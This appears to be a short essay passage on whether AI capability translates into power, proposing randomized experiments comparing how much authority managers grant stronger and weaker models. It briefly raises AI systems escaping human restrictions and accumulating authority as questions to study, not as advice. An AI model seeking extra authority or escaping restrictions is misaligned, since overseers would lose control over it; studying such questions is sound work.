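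AI models now beat most experts on hard mathematics, yet none holds public office. This doesn't show whether intelligence helps in gaining political power, because the law would keep a model out of parliament however politically useful its intelligence was. Models' lack of office is evidence only against the extreme view that mathematical brilliance is already enough for a system to escape human restrictions.

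Companies could learn more by randomly assigning models to similar jobs. If two models of different ability managed similar accounts with the same spending limits, the company could compare how much money they earned and how often managers agreed to give them more authority. Because the assignment would be random, better treatment of the stronger model at the start could not explain any difference in results.
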